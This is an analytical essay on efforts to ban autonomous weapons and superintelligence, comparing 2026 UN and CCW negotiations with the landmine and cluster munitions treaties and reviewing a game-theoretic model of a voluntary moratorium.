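The proposed ban on certain autonomous weapons includes no condition for lifting it, yet most governments now want negotiations on the subject. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that mainly arranged more consultations. In October 2026 its First Committee, where all member states can vote on disarmament, approved a more ambitious resolution calling for an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. Support was about the same, with 163 states backing the resolution, according to Anews.

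The resolution is not binding, and a government can vote to negotiate without accepting the prohibitions that Stop Killer Robots wants. Anews reports that, by the campaign's own count, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the CCW's review conference the following month. That is fewer than 163 partly because only 128 states belong to the CCW.

That conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November after overnight negotiations. It gave the CCW's experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Decisions in Geneva require consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal, whereas in the First Committee the three would have lost the vote.

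The consensus rule also let governments disrupt the timetable. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and similar disputes stopped the conference from reviewing how well states were applying the existing convention. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots complained that observers and campaigners were excluded from many of the discussions, which limited their chance to influence the result.

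The categorical wording does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Before the conference, the experts, who also work by consensus, had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be a treaty. Governments that object to new law can accept quite strict language in a non-binding document, so their agreement on the draft does not prove that they would accept the same text as a treaty. But a condition for lifting the ban would have done little to satisfy a government that wanted no binding rule of any duration.

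Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and urged states to pursue the strongest possible instrument, according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving to the General Assembly, which could start negotiations by majority vote. A treaty made there would probably lack the states with the most advanced weapons, as two earlier disarmament treaties did.

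### Landmines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel landmines were on the CCW's agenda before autonomous weapons. In 1996 its members agreed by consensus on new limits for mines, but not on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they finished a treaty in Oslo in September 1997. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, a delay before the main obligations applied and a definition that would exclude some of its mines. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. Russia and China also stayed out, but 122 states signed that December.

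A treaty that allowed mines for defending a threatened border might have been easier to comply with, and the five European states that gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 could perhaps have stayed in. But many governments consider at least one of their borders threatened, and exempting all of them would have left little of the ban.

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area, makes exceptions. *The Prohibition of Cluster Munitions* (2009), by Brian Rappert and Richard Moyes, describes how governments agreed on them. Earlier talks had focused on which cluster munitions caused unacceptable harm, so critics had to prove their case against each type. In the new talks, led by Norway, governments began with a broad prohibition and made any state that wanted an exemption justify it. If the state lacked the evidence, its weapon remained banned.

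This resembles a lifting condition, because the weapon stayed forbidden until somebody made the case for it. But governments heard the arguments before they finished the treaty, and wrote the successful ones into the definition. A weapon falls outside the ban if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. A manufacturer can design a new weapon to meet these criteria without any council having to rule that cluster munitions in general have become safe.

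The exemption protected artillery shells such as Germany's SMArt 155, which releases two submunitions that use their own sensors to search for vehicles. That probably made the treaty easier for Germany to accept. It also means that a humanitarian treaty exempts weapons that count as autonomous under the definition campaigners use now.

The cluster munitions treaty had more flexible wording than the landmine treaty but won less support, which suggests that flexibility was not the key. Ninety-four states signed it when it opened in December 2008, and the United States, Russia and China again did not join. Its exceptions did not prevent departures either. Lithuania left in March 2025 for much the same reason that it later left the landmine treaty, while Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined. The comparison is rough, because cluster munitions were more useful to modern armies than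 anti-personnel mines. With stricter wording, the 2008 treaty might have won even fewer signatures.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They looked at how campaigners presented each issue, whom they worked with and which institutions they used. They concluded that Stop Killer Robots had modelled its strategy too closely on past successes and was unlikely to get a binding treaty that way. Unlike autonomy, mines and cluster munitions were physical objects with visible victims, so copying the word "ban" from those campaigns did not bring the same result.

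### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

In a May 2026 paper that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues ask whether governments might halt superintelligence out of self-interest. They respond to critics who say that every country would gain by continuing while others stopped. Two of the paper's seven authors work for FLI, including FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre.

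They imagine two rival states, each of which can race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of the system, both states suffer a loss of *C*. Pausing makes a safe outcome certain, while racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins.

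Suppose the rival is pausing. A state then does best to pause as well if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both behave the same way, and *s* is the chance that a win by racing is safe, which the authors set at 0.85. *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing and equals (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology.

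For two evenly matched states, with *P* at 0.5, *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. Pausing together is therefore stable if both governments think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Below that threshold, both race. A second formula, which applies when the rival races, gives a higher threshold of about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, each government would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and would race if it did not.

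An unequal contest can be harder to stop. If the leading state has a 90 per cent chance of winning and *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The weaker state still does best to race, because racing is its only real hope of catching up. It would join a pause only if it put *C* at about 3.7 or higher.

The key condition is therefore that governments fear losing control enough, compared with what they expect to gain by winning. Greater uncertainty about the technology and a smaller advantage for the winner both reduce the fear required. The authors accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but think fear of superintelligence is growing. Part of their evidence is weak, because they treat a Reuters/Ipsos poll as confirming FLI's 64 per cent, although that poll was about a different question, whether AI threatened humanity.

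The outcome in the model depends on what governments believe, and Trump's public statements point towards a race. According to Roll Call, he told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which suggests a *W* close to 1. He also called the danger a hoax, which implies a very low *C*. A treaty's wording would not change either belief.

The model bears on the difference between a permanent ban and a conditional one, though the paper doesn't discuss it. When both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, and does so safely, so the equations describe a temporary halt that succeeds. Under a permanent ban neither state would win, and the model includes no value for that outcome. A government that wanted the medical and economic benefits might accept only the temporary halt, while one that feared domination by its rival might prefer that nobody ever won.

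The assumption that a pause guarantees safety is also generous, because it presumes that whoever lifts the halt will judge correctly. The authors mention other simplifications, such as limiting the contest to two states and a single decision. They expect that more states would make a stable moratorium less likely.

### Forum, military value and money

The two meetings on autonomous weapons in autumn 2026 come close to testing whether the choice of forum affects the outcome. Within about a month, most of the same governments considered much the same request for negotiations. It succeeded in New York, under majority voting, and then failed in Geneva, under consensus, a difference that its wording can't explain.

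A weapon's military value has a separate effect on support for a ban. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, with no lifting condition, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined. The major powers could do without those weapons. Armies expect far more from autonomous weapons and already use autonomous functions in war, so governments have stronger reasons to veto a treaty on them under the CCW's consensus rule, and the CCW has failed to produce one.

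Superintelligence has military value too, but far more money is at stake than with any of these weapons. Landmines were cheap, and no large part of any economy depended on selling them. Trump objected to AI regulation partly because he thought it could drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. Casar told his radio interviewer that Republican leaders were courting AI billionaires for campaign contributions. No landmine maker had comparable means of influencing an election, whether or not Casar was right about the leaders' motives.

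A condition could soften commercial resistance because it lets companies hope to sell the technology later. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported a slower pace of development, which is some evidence that they can accept delay. But they were discussing a coordinated slowdown, and a company willing to slow down alongside its rivals might still fight a legal prohibition that only scientists and the public could end. If it expected the scientists never to agree to end the prohibition, it might fight it almost as hard as a permanent ban.
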